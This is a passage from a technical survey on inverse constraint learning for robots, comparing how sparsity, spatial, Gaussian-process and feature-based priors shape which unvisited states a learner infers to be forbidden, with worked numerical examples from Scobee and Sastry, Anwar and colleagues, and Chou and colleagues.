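This threshold is a sparsity prior in disguise. The divergence equals a constant minus the average log-likelihood per trip, so a ban that rules out a share $p$ of the remaining trips reduces it by exactly $-\log(1-p)$. The algorithm therefore adds a ban only if

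$$-\log(1-p) > d.$$

Scobee and Sastry chose $d = 0.1$, which requires a $p$ of at least 9.5%. This is the earlier inclusion rule with $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$ set to $Nd$, so the implied rate $\rho$ falls as the number of demonstrations $N$ grows, which would not happen with a prior fixed in advance. With 10 demonstrations, $d = 0.1$ corresponds to $\rho = 0.27$. With 100, it corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 1 in 22,000.

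The difference matters for constraints that drivers would seldom run into. If 5% of trips would pass through a forbidden cell if it were allowed, a learner with $\rho = 0.05$ adds the cell to the most probable set after 58 trips without a visit, while the greedy algorithm never adds it, however many trips it observes.

This may be a reasonable tradeoff because the model of the demonstrator is always slightly wrong. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of trips will cross a permitted cell, and the true figure is 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that a record of 1,000 trips contains no visit to that cell, in which case the Bayes factor in favour of a constraint that doesn't exist is about $10^{22}$. No sensible value of $\rho$ can offset a factor that large. A fixed threshold avoids the error because it ignores any $p$ below 9.5%, regardless of the number of trips.

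Scobee and Sastry varied the threshold $d$ and the number of demonstrations in their simulated grid, with ten independent draws for each combination. They measured the false-positive rate, the proportion of selected bans that were not in the true set. The rate was higher with lower thresholds and with fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trips could match the recorded ones closely even though many of the selected bans were false.

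Chance explains most of this pattern. If a permitted cell carries 20% of the traffic, the probability that every driver misses it is about 11% with ten drivers and about 2 in 10 billion with 100. But the false-positive rate doesn't count true constraints the algorithm missed, so a threshold high enough to select only the most obvious ban would score very well. These results support the claim that small sets avoid false prohibitions, but they don't show that the states left out of the set are permitted.

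Scobee and Sastry's experiment with human volunteers used the same threshold of 0.1, on a floor divided into cells one foot square, and produced three false bans. If each of the 16 volunteers contributed one path, a permitted cell that people cross 10% of the time had an 18.5% chance of staying unvisited, so a few false bans are about what one would expect. With 16 paths, an explicit prior with $\rho = 0.05$ would have required a $p$ of at least 16.8% to ban a cell. This might have prevented some of the false bans, but it might also have missed some of the cells that the obstacle really covered.

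### A penalty on the size of the constraint

Listing the candidate bans is impossible when states are continuous, as they are for a simulated robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network $\zeta$ that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, with values near 1 meaning permitted. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores along it. Because a network with limited data tends to overfit, they add a further term to the quantity that training maximises:

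$$-\delta \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{S}} \big(1 - \zeta(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of trajectories that the learner's current policy produces, and $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The term pushes the network to score trajectories as permitted unless the data contain evidence against this. Its stated purpose is to select the fewest constraints that best explain the expert's behaviour. The survey presents the penalty in VICRL, the variational method from the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, as an extension of this term.

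This penalty resembles a sparsity prior, since adding a penalty to a log-likelihood is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by a prior. However, the penalty is summed only over trajectories that a demonstrator or the current policy follows, so a region that neither enters contributes nothing, whether the network scores it as permitted or forbidden. For cells like B to E, the penalty does not directly push the network to score them as permitted unless the policy enters them during training, and the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates from other places.

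Anwar and colleagues ran experiments that show the harm that excessive prohibition can do. They first trained on a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to move backwards beyond a certain distance. They then transferred the learned constraint to a point-shaped robot that earned reward for moving in a circle, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. They repeated the procedure with two comparison methods, a plain classifier that distinguished expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent and an adaptation of a well-known imitation-learning method.

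On the new robots, neither comparison method violated the constraint, but both earned less reward than an agent trained without knowledge of it, even though any violation ended that agent's run. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two methods had forbidden too many states and actions. The imitation-learning variant had performed as well as their own method on the original task, so its excess prohibitions became visible only when the task changed.

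This is good evidence that over-prohibition is a real problem, but weak evidence that the size penalty solves it. The three methods differ in several ways, and Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of removing two other components of their method, but not of removing the penalty.

### Bayesian methods with a flat prior

Methods that compute a full posterior could easily include a low $\rho$, but the best-known ones seem not to. One of these is Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), by Papadimitriou and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL represents a constraint set as a binary string with one digit per state, and infers both the string and the size of the penalty for a violation. They describe its prior as "uninformative". If that means every string is equally probable, this is again the fair-coin prior, with $\rho = 0.5$.

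Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and produces safer policies. It can also learn from incomplete trips, and even from isolated state-action pairs. A hierarchical version reduces computation by inferring constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combining them. These results are compatible with a flat prior, which has little influence except in no-evidence states. In those states, tiny differences in likelihood determine whether the single most probable set of constraints includes the state.

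*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes an algorithm that infers constraints from demonstrations a person has sorted into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Each feature has an indicator that is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm repeatedly picks a feature at random and either flips its indicator or adjusts the size of its penalty. It always keeps a change that doesn't lower the likelihood. If the change does lower it, the algorithm keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one.

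This acceptance rule contains no term for the prior, which amounts to a flat prior on the indicators. If a feature has no effect on how well the model explains the sorted groups, flipping its indicator leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the algorithm accepts every flip and the indicator is 1 about half the time. Making constraints rare would only require choosing $\rho$ and multiplying the acceptance ratio by $\rho/(1-\rho)$ when a flip turns a constraint on, and by the inverse when it turns one off.

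### Learning the rate from the demonstrations

A designer can treat $\rho$ as unknown and estimate it from the trips instead of fixing it at 5%. The usual choice of prior is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ has mean $a/(a+b)$. Each state that the demonstrations show to be forbidden adds 1 to $a$, and each one they show to be permitted adds 1 to $b$. A $\text{Beta}(1,19)$ prior has a mean of 0.05 and the same weight as about 20 imaginary earlier observations.

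Suppose the trips show that six states are forbidden and four are permitted. The distribution becomes $\text{Beta}(7,23)$, whose mean is 7/30, or about 0.23. The learner's probability that a state is forbidden rises from 5% to 23% for every no-evidence state, regardless of its distance or appearance. For a route through ten such states, the probability that all of them are permitted falls from 66% to 10%.

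Under this prior, the states are no longer independent. They are linked only through the common rate, which allows what Gustafson calls indirect learning. Learning that a state is forbidden raises the estimated rate, and learning that one is permitted lowers it. If the trips on the example floor establish that cell A is forbidden and that 30 cells on the drivers' routes are permitted, the rate falls to 3.9%, and cells B to E become slightly less likely to be forbidden.

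A learner that estimates how common constraints are from settled cells alone will underestimate them. Suppose an unconstrained driver would cross each of a set of cells on 5% of trips, and a single visit shows that a cell is permitted. After 20 trips, drivers will have visited about 64% of the permitted cells. For the forbidden cells, the learner's probability that each is forbidden will have risen only from 5% to about 13%, so none of them counts as settled. A full Bayesian calculation avoids this error by counting each unvisited cell in proportion to the probability that it is forbidden, given that no one has visited it.

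The settled states are not a random sample of the floor, which is a deeper problem that no calculation can fix. A state's status becomes clear only if drivers go there or would have gone there, so nearly all the evidence comes from attractive routes. Applying the resulting rate to cells like C, D and E assumes that prohibitions are equally common where drivers have no reason to go.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People tend to make rules where someone would otherwise do the wrong thing, so they rarely put barriers around corners that no one visits. If so, 23% is too high for the rest of the floor. But builders lay out the main aisles for traffic and put machinery, storage pits and electrical cabinets elsewhere, which would make 23% too low.

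The designer could use two rates, one for attractive places and one for all others. With a separate $\text{Beta}(1,19)$ prior for each, the same ten settled states raise the first rate to 23% and leave the second at 5%. If the designer instead assumes that the two rates are related, the second changes too, to a value that depends on the assumed relationship. The designer can't tell from the demonstrations which version is right, because all ten settled states are attractive places.

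### What counts as one constraint

Whether a set of constraints is small also depends on what counts as one constraint. Scobee and Sastry count a ban on a feature as one constraint even if it closes 30 cells, so their method can prefer a general ban to a list of bans on individual cells. Description-length priors over rules develop this idea further. With a prior over cells alone, the outcome depends on how finely someone happened to divide the floor.

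Suppose we divide cell A, which an unconstrained driver would cross on 40% of trips, into four narrow parallel lanes, each carrying 10%. The record is still 20 trips with no crossings. With $\rho = 0.05$ for each lane, forbidding all four raises the log-likelihood by 10.2 but lowers the log prior probability by 11.8. Forbidding fewer lanes also lowers the log prior by more than it raises the log-likelihood, so the most probable constraint set is now empty. Under the full posterior, each lane has only a 37% chance of being forbidden, compared with 99.93% for the undivided cell, and there is a 20% chance that no lane is forbidden.

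Under the independent prior, four closed warehouse lanes in a row count as four separate coincidences, although a single pallet or painted line would close them all. A learner can avoid this only if its prior makes neighbouring cells likely to share a status.

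## Priors that spread forbiddenness through space

Most things that put a place off limits, such as a pallet, a stairwell or a patch of wet floor, cover several neighbouring cells. Physical limits also come in unbroken ranges, since a car that can't reach 180 km/h can't reach 190 either. A prior can reflect this by making neighbours likely to share a status while keeping the overall rate of forbidden cells the same.

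The prior over the four narrow lanes can instead make each lane's status depend on the lane before it. Suppose a lane is forbidden with probability 90% after a forbidden lane and about 0.5% after a permitted one, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. The same 20 trips without a crossing then give a 98.8% probability that all four lanes are closed and less than a 0.1% probability that all four are open, compared with 20% under the independent prior.

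The link between neighbours also affects the learner's beliefs about cells that no driver has a reason to visit. If the row continues past a known forbidden cell, the next cell has a 90% probability of being forbidden. The probability falls to 59% five cells along and 15% twenty cells along, and eventually returns to 5%.

Clustering also makes long routes less risky. The chance of meeting at least one forbidden cell among ten no-evidence cells in a row falls from 40% to 9%, because the same expected number of forbidden cells is grouped in fewer places.

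### Routes the demonstrator turned down

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume a demonstrator who minimises a known cost function, such as path length. If the demonstrator always finds the lowest-cost permitted route, any lower-cost route with the same start and goal that the vehicle could physically have followed must be forbidden, so at least one cell on it must be in the unsafe set.

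Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A candidate unsafe set has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{z \in \xi} O(z) = 0 \ \text{ for every demonstration } \xi, \qquad \sum_{z \in \xi'} O(z) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every cheaper trajectory } \xi'.$$

This is the limit of the maximum-entropy model as the demonstrator becomes perfectly optimal. The demonstrations either rule out a candidate set of constraints or are compatible with it. Except when there are ties between equally good routes, all compatible sets give the demonstrations the same probability, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

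Usually too many trajectories score better than the demonstration to list them all, so the method samples them at random. A long one provides little information, because any of its cells might be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also keep most of a demonstrated path and vary only a short piece. If the better-scoring version differs from the demonstration in a single cell, that cell must be unsafe.

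A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle and four demonstrations illustrates the effect. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that avoid all the demonstrated cells | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets that also block every cheaper trajectory | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The 256 sets in the last column are all the ways of labelling the eight cells that no demonstration entered as safe or unsafe. Three of these sets also block the lower-cost trajectories. The same six cells are unsafe in all three, which differ only in whether one, the other, or both of the remaining two cells are unsafe. Chou and colleagues explain that no task has a lower-cost route through just one of those two cells, so further demonstrations can't separate the three sets.

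The prior also determines the answer for the doorway and the storeroom, which posed the same problem. If the learner replaces the independent 5% prior with the 90% rule for these two neighbours, the probability that both are forbidden rises from 2.6% to 82%, and the probability that the storeroom is forbidden rises from 51% to 91%.

Some cells are unsafe in every compatible set. The method finds them by marking one cell at a time as safe and checking whether any compatible set remains. These proofs need no prior about the obstacle's shape, but they cover very little of a large obstacle. The learner can prove a state unsafe only from a trajectory whose other states are all known to be safe. The state must then be within one step of safe ground, so only an outer shell of the obstacle can be proved unsafe. The shell is as thick as the distance the robot can cover in one step, and in continuous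 time it shrinks to the boundary. Once the learner knows that the shell is closed, the interior is a no-evidence region, like the storeroom behind a forbidden doorway.

To fill in the rest, Chou and colleagues choose the compatible set with the lowest value of

$$E = \sum_i \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \big(O(z_i) - O(z_j)\big)^2.$$

Each pair of neighbours with different statuses adds to $E$, so on a grid of safe and unsafe cells, $E$ measures the length of the obstacle's outline. Minimising $E$ gives the most probable set under a prior proportional to $e^{-E}$. This prior fills holes in an obstacle. It also tends to permit an isolated cell with no evidence, because forbidding that cell would add four sides to the outline.

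In one simulation, this preference for short outlines recovered a U-shaped obstacle with zero error. The provably unsafe cells alone had left out the parts along its long straight edges, where no shorter route enters at just one point. The result shows that the preference works well for solid shapes, but not whether real prohibitions are solid shapes.

The method also depends on how close the demonstrator comes to the best route. Chou and colleagues tested this with people steering a simulated car. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a trajectory being unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost rose. The errors were larger than in their other experiments, which they expected because some trajectories would be mislabeled.

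### Assuming a fixed shape

A stronger assumption is that the unsafe set has a particular shape, such as an interval, a box or a union of a few boxes. The learner then only has to work out the shape's position and size.

Suppose the states are points on a line from 0 to 10. The learner knows that 5 is forbidden, and demonstrations have visited 2 and 8. Its prior allows exactly one forbidden interval. This interval must contain 5 and exclude 2 and 8, so its left end is between 2 and 5, and all positions in that range are equally likely under the prior. Point 3 is forbidden if the left end is between 2 and 3, which has probability 1/3. Point 4 is forbidden with probability 2/3.

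Point 1 is forbidden with probability 0, even though nobody visited it and perhaps nobody had a reason to. The designers chose a prior that allows only one obstacle, and one interval can't contain both 1 and 5 without also containing 2. *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* (Chou, 2022) gives another example in which no interval that fits the data can include a state beyond the outermost safe points.

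If the prior had instead included a 20% chance of a second obstacle between 0 and 2, with a 50% chance that this obstacle covered point 1, the learner would give point 1 a 10% probability of being forbidden. The demonstrations fit both priors equally well.

Bayes' rule also cannot revise a probability of exactly zero. If someone later tells the robot that point 1 is forbidden, no single interval fits all its information, and the update divides zero by zero. Designers respond by adding shapes. Wang, Chou and Berenson, in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, did this for a comparison method that had to represent a tree-like obstacle as a union of boxes. Fewer than ten boxes fitted poorly, and with more than ten the optimiser found only poor solutions within its one-hour limit.

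A prior that favours fewer boxes is a sparsity prior, but boxes are a better unit to count than cells because one box can cover all four narrow lanes. If the designers also specify probabilities for the boxes' positions and sizes, the learner can account for the remaining uncertainty, as the planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) does when it minimises the expected number of violations.

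### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) prior makes nearby states likely to be alike without fixing the number or shape of the obstacles. A GP is a probability distribution over functions. In constraint learning, the function $g$ assigns a number to each state, with $g > 0$ meaning forbidden and $g \leq 0$ meaning permitted. Before any observations, the values of $g$ at any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution.

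As the textbook chapter *12.4 Gaussian processes* sets out, two functions fully specify a GP. The mean function $m(x)$ is the value that the prior expects at $x$. The covariance function $k(x, x')$, or kernel, describes how strongly the values at two states vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_g^2 \, e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2}.$$

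Here $\sigma_g$ is the prior standard deviation of $g$ at any one state, and $\ell$ is the length-scale, the distance over which values stay similar. The correlation between the values of $g$ at two states is 0.61 when the states are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the learner has observed values $Y$ at states $X$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean and variance at another state $z$ are

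$$\mu(z) = m(z) + k(z, X)\,[k(X,X) + \sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,(Y - m(X)),$$

$$v(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,X)\,[k(X,X) + \sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,z).$$

The probability that $z$ is forbidden is $\Phi(\mu(z)/\sqrt{v(z)})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The posterior mean $\mu(z)$ differs from the prior mean only to the extent that the observations differ from what the prior predicted and are correlated with $z$. Far from all the observations, these correlations vanish and the posterior matches the prior.

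A single observation can show this. Let $\sigma_g$ and $\ell$ both be 1, and suppose the learner observes $g = 1$ at one point, without noise. The table gives the probability that a state at a given distance from that point is forbidden, for three constant prior means.

| Distance from the observed point | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean −1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
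| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Before the observation | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The three learners nearly agree about states close to the observation. For a state three length-scales away, one learner gives a probability of 1 in 2 that it is forbidden, and another gives 1 in 20. The kernel controls how far away the observation affects beliefs, and the mean controls what the learner believes beyond that distance.

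According to the textbook chapter, people often set the mean to zero to simplify calculations, although a GP doesn't require it. A zero mean is harmless in many regression problems, where the analyst can subtract the average of the data first. But when the sign of $g$ decides whether a state is forbidden, a zero mean gives each unexplored state a prior probability of one half of being forbidden. The fair-coin prior does the same, but under the GP neighbouring states also tend to share the same status.

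The length-scale also determines how large a typical obstacle is. Rice's formula gives the average rate at which a random function of this kind crosses zero along a straight line. With a mean of 0, forbidden and permitted stretches both average 3.1 length-scales. With a mean of −1, forbidden stretches average 1.6 length-scales and permitted ones 8.7. Designers may find these numbers easier to judge than a kernel, and could use them to check whether a proposed prior resembles the building the robot will work in.

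### Finding the boundary from the demonstrations

Real problems don't supply observations such as $g = 1$ at a given point, so Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, infer them from the shape of the demonstrated paths. Similarly, a string pulled tight around a post is straight except where the post pushes it aside, at right angles to the post's surface. The string's shape alone therefore shows where it touches the post and which way the surface faces there.

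The mathematical counterpart is a set of requirements called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy under mild assumptions. If $c$ is the demonstrator's cost and $x_t$ the state at time $t$, the conditions include

$$\nabla c(\xi) + (\text{terms for known constraints}) + \sum_t \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t) = 0, \qquad \lambda_t \geq 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, g(x_t) = 0.$$

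The multiplier $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the unknown constraint pushes on the trajectory at time $t$. The last condition requires $\lambda_t$ to be zero unless the constraint is tight, meaning that the trajectory is on the constraint's boundary, where $g(x_t) = 0$.

The method uses these conditions in four steps.

1. For each time step, it tries to satisfy the conditions with the unknown constraint's multipliers set to zero. If this is impossible, something other than the known constraints must be holding the demonstrator back, so $g(x_t) = 0$.
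2. At these tight points, it sets the multipliers to 1 and solves for the gradient $\nabla g(x_t)$ that restores the balance. This gives the direction from permitted into forbidden territory, though not how steeply $g$ rises. It keeps only the points where no other direction would fit.
3. It fits a GP to the zero values and the gradients at those points. The training chooses the kernel's settings to make these data probable, with a penalty if the demonstrated states don't come out as permitted by a chosen margin.
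4. A planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the robot's starting state. Before it adds a state, it uses the joint normal distribution to calculate the probability that the entire path to that state is permitted. It adds the state only if this probability is at least $1 - \delta$, which keeps the probability of a violation at or below $\delta$.

The first step can miss points of contact. If a wall runs alongside a straight path, the demonstrator would have gone straight without the wall too, so the path doesn't show that the wall is there. But the test can distinguish different causes of a bend. In the car experiment, it correctly found no contact on a trajectory that curved only because of how the car moves.

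### Results on a car, a quadrotor and an arm

Chou and colleagues tested their method in simulation. A car had to stay below a maximum elevation in hilly terrain without a map of the hills. A quadrotor had to avoid a tree-like obstacle in one task and two boxes in another. A three-link arm moving in a plane had to avoid an obstacle with an irregular outline. They compared their method with an earlier one that represents the unsafe set as a union of boxes.

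Each entry in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly classified as permitted, followed by the percentage wrongly classified as forbidden. In the middle column, states are classified only by the sign of the GP's posterior mean. In the next column, a state counts as permitted only if the mean is at least 2.33 posterior standard deviations below zero, which corresponds to 99% confidence.

| Task | Demonstrations | GP, mean only | GP, 99% confidence | Union of boxes |
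|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on hilly terrain | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.04 / 66 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.00 / 38 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Three-link arm | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.003 / 73 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

A neural network trained on the same tight points did worse than the GP, wrongly permitting between 11% and 23% of the states in these four tasks.

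The box method was perfect when the obstacle was two boxes and the researchers had told it so. With the other shapes, it left much of the unsafe set uncovered, partly because the optimiser ran out of time after one hour for the car, two for the tree and six for the arm. But a union of boxes also classifies everything outside the boxes as permitted, so the method wrongly permits any unsafe states the boxes miss. This makes a fixed shape a risky prior unless the shape is known.

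Many of the GP's errors were inside obstacles. The posterior mean classified the middles of two hills and the interior of the boxes as permitted. All the data are on boundaries, so the centre of a large obstacle can be as far from the data as open ground on the other side of the map. In both places the posterior mean returns to the prior mean. If the prior mean is zero or below, the centre of the obstacle is classified as permitted. This does little harm as long as the forbidden shell around it has no gaps, because the robot can't get in.

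The planner required a safety probability of 90%. All five plans shown for the car and all six for the tree obeyed the true constraint. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each plan had only a 70% chance of being safe, all five car plans would still be safe 17% of the time. The 90% figure also depends on the true constraint being a typical draw from the fitted GP, which demonstrations can't confirm for places the demonstrator never approached.

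### What the planner does far from the data

The extra safety makes the GP wrongly forbid more states, between 38% and 87% of them in the "99% confidence" column. Chou and colleagues see advantages in this, because plans stay near the demonstrations and away from constraints the robot doesn't know about, but they also list it as a limitation, since it may restrict the robot needlessly. The earlier version of the method by Wang and colleagues had the same tradeoff on the tree task with only 13 demonstrations. The 99% margin reduced wrong permissions from 1.1% to 0.002% but raised wrong prohibitions from 0.5% to 68%.

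It is unclear how much of this caution comes from the prior mean, because neither version specifies the mean function that the software fitted. In both versions, the kernel is squared exponential and the printed formulas for the posterior contain no mean term, which corresponds to a prior mean of zero. However, Wang and colleagues used GPyTorch, which can also fit a constant mean along with the kernel. They also defined the permitted states as those with $g \leq \theta$ and chose $\theta$ to fit the demonstrations, which has the same effect as keeping the threshold at zero and lowering the prior mean by $\theta$.

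The reported error rates narrow down the fitted model's posterior, whichever prior mean it used. On the car's map, requiring a margin of one standard deviation raised the share of states wrongly forbidden from 0.4% to 59%. So for about 58% of the states, all of them in fact permitted, the posterior mean was between zero and one standard deviation below it, which corresponds to a 16% to 50% probability of being forbidden. The first two columns of the single-observation table have the same two limits, so the result fits a prior mean anywhere from zero to one standard deviation below zero.

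Such beliefs are enough to keep a careful robot out of unexplored areas altogether. A planner that requires 90% safety can't enter a state far from the data unless the prior mean is at least 1.28 standard deviations below zero. With a mean of −1, a far-off state has an 84% chance of being permitted, so the robot stays out. With a mean of −1.645, the chance is 95%, and the robot can pass through one far-off state. It can also pass through two that are too far apart to be correlated, since $0.95^2$ is just over 90%, but not three. The prior mean may therefore determine where the robot can go, even if the designer never thought about it.

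Fitting the mean to the data doesn't solve this. The method collects only points where $g = 0$, since it can identify a constraint only by its boundary. These points contain little information about how far below zero $g$ usually is on open floor, and a constant mean fitted to them may be misleading elsewhere.

### Thin walls, sharp corners and the wrong length-scale

Spatial smoothness suits the car task, where $g$ can be the elevation minus the limit, because elevation changes gradually. It suits a glass partition less well. If drivers work on both sides of the partition and never have a reason to cross from one side to the other, their paths don't bend around it, so there are no tight points.

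A GP can assign very low probability to such a partition. Let the prior mean be 0 and the length-scale 1, and suppose the learner assigns $g = -1$ to two points one unit apart. The probability that the midpoint is forbidden is then less than one in a billion, because $g$ would have to rise above zero and fall back to $-1$ within that unit, which has almost no probability under the prior. Spatial smoothness therefore makes the robot overconfident about a place nobody crossed, even though it made the robot cautious far from the data.

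Thin obstacles also cause problems for the candidate-set method from 2018. The proof that its "guaranteed unsafe" states are unsafe requires the obstacle to be at least as thick as the distance the robot covers in one step. In some of the simulated demonstrations, straight lines between consecutive recorded positions cut through the obstacle, because only the recorded positions had to avoid it. A robot that moves in large steps could cross a thin wall in the same way.

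Sharp corners cause smaller errors. A box's surface changes direction abruptly at its edges, but functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel are smooth everywhere. When Chou and colleagues fitted the two-box obstacle, the learned surface had ripples near the edges, which they call ringing. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a method that uses a GP to choose new demonstrations. In a test on four shapes in the plane, its accuracy was 99.5% or higher on the three curved shapes and 97.6% on the rectangle. Smoothness is a plausible cause of this difference, but perhaps not the only one, since one of the curved shapes was slightly harder than the rectangle when demonstrations were chosen randomly.

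A badly chosen length-scale can have larger effects, and the demonstrations can test it only near places where paths touched something. Suppose the drivers' routes wind between wide storage racks, and the fitted length-scale is 3 metres. Elsewhere the building has narrow posts, for which 1 metre would be right. With a prior mean of −1, the learner would give a state 3 metres from a post a 61% probability of being forbidden instead of 16%, and the robot would take long detours around the post. If the drivers had worked among the posts instead, a rack's influence in the learner's model would end after a metre or two. Designers can let the length-scale vary from place to place, but they must then choose its value where there is no data.

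All these methods also depend on what counts as near. In another experiment from 2018, Chou and colleagues modelled a robot that slips if the ground is too steep. They divided the range of slopes into intervals, instead of dividing the map into cells, and looked for unsafe slopes. A single demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. The robot then had a belief about every hillside on the map, including those far from the demonstrated path, because equally steep hillsides count as near each other wherever they are.

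## Priors that tie forbiddenness to features and rules

Many prohibitions work like the slope limit, because people tend to forbid kinds of things. A site manager who wants to keep robots off some of the floor can paint it red instead of listing the cells one by one. Because shared features matter more than distance, a learner that sees drivers avoid one red cell then has reason to avoid red cells at the other end of the building, even if everything in between is permitted.

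### One ban, many places

Scobee and Sastry define the constraint for a feature $\phi_i$ as

$$C_{\phi_i} = \{(s,a) : \phi_i(s,a) > 0\},$$

which is every pair of state and action where the feature has a value above zero. A ban on a single cell is a special case, because that cell can have a feature of its own that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The same is true of a ban on a single action.

Suppose a learner considers only constraints that ban floor types, and gives each type an independent 5% chance of being forbidden. After the 20 trips on the example floor, it is 99.93% sure that red flooring is forbidden. It is therefore equally sure that cell C, which is red but far from any route, is forbidden.

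The learner generalizes permission as widely as prohibition. Because the drivers crossed ordinary flooring, it gives cells B and D zero probability of being forbidden, even though B is next to A and a prior based on spatial smoothness would suggest that B is forbidden. Inferring permission also takes much less evidence than inferring prohibition. If the model allows no violations, one driver who carelessly clips the corner of a red cell is enough for the learner to conclude that every red cell in the building is permitted.

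No driver crossed cell E's unique surface or had a reason to, so it keeps its 5% prior.

Feature constraints can also combine weak evidence from many cells into strong evidence. Suppose there are 40 green cells, an unconstrained driver would cross each one on 1% of trips, and no trip would cross more than one. If 20 trips all avoid these cells, the Bayes factor for a ban on any one cell is 1.2. But a ban on green flooring would block 40% of trips, so its Bayes factor is about 27,000, the same as for cell A.

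Whether cell C is forbidden is less clear if the learner also considers bans on single cells, since drivers might have avoided A for a reason peculiar to A. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm picks whichever ban rules out the most probability. A ban on red blocks every trip through A plus any trip through other red cells, so the algorithm always chooses it over a ban on A alone, provided that no demonstration breaks it. The algorithm would forbid C even if the ban on red blocked only one more trip in 10,000 than the ban on A.

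A learner that keeps the full posterior treats such a small difference as almost no evidence. With a 5% prior on red flooring and 5% on each individual cell, it ends up 51% sure that red is forbidden and 54% sure that C is. The prior odds between general and particular bans determine these figures, and the 20 trips hardly affect them.

### Features that occur together

Even if every constraint is general, the learner may not know which feature the drivers were avoiding. Suppose cell A also has a low ceiling, and red flooring and low ceilings each have an independent 10% prior probability of being forbidden. As with the doorway and the storeroom, the trips make it nearly certain that at least one of the two features is forbidden, so each has a posterior probability of $0.1/(1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 53%.

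Here, though, the uncertainty affects cells throughout the building. A distant red cell with a high ceiling has a 53% chance of being forbidden, and so does an ordinary cell with a low ceiling. Only the prior can distinguish the two features, however many similar trips the learner watches.

| Prior for red flooring | Prior for low ceilings | Red flooring after the trips | Low ceilings after the trips |
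|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 53% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If a driver instead crosses a red cell with a high ceiling, the learner infers that red flooring is allowed and becomes almost certain that low ceilings are forbidden.

However, this conclusion assumes that the features act separately. Drivers might be allowed to cross red flooring and to pass under low ceilings, but not to do both at once. If the learner also gives this combined ban a 10% prior, each of the three bans has a probability of 37% after the original trips. After the trip over red flooring with a high ceiling, the probability that low ceilings are forbidden everywhere rises only to 53%, because the combined ban explains the record equally well.

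### Weights instead of yes-or-no bans

Some methods give each feature a numerical weight and add the weights up. Let $g(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $g > 0$ means forbidden, as in the Gaussian process models. Suppose the prior on the weights $w$ is normal with mean $m$ and covariance $\sigma_w^2 I$, and the learner has observed $g$ at some states with noise variance $\sigma^2$. If the rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the feature lists of those states, the posterior covariance of the weights is

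$$\Sigma = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_w^2} I + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \Phi\right)^{-1}.$$

Now take a direction $u$ in the space of weights that the data never touch, meaning that $\Phi u = 0$. The second term in the brackets vanishes when it multiplies $u$, so

$$\Sigma u = \sigma_w^2\, u.$$

The mean and variance along $u$ therefore keep their prior values, with the variance equal to $\sigma_w^2$. In the simplest case, a feature is absent from all the data and $u$ points along that feature's weight.

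When two features always occur together, observations don't reduce the learner's uncertainty about the difference between their weights. Suppose red flooring and low ceilings both have a weight with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner finds that $g = 2$ at a cell with both. It now knows the sum of the weights, but the difference between them still has a variance of 2. Each weight now has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so a cell with only one of the features has a 92% chance of being forbidden, up from 50%.

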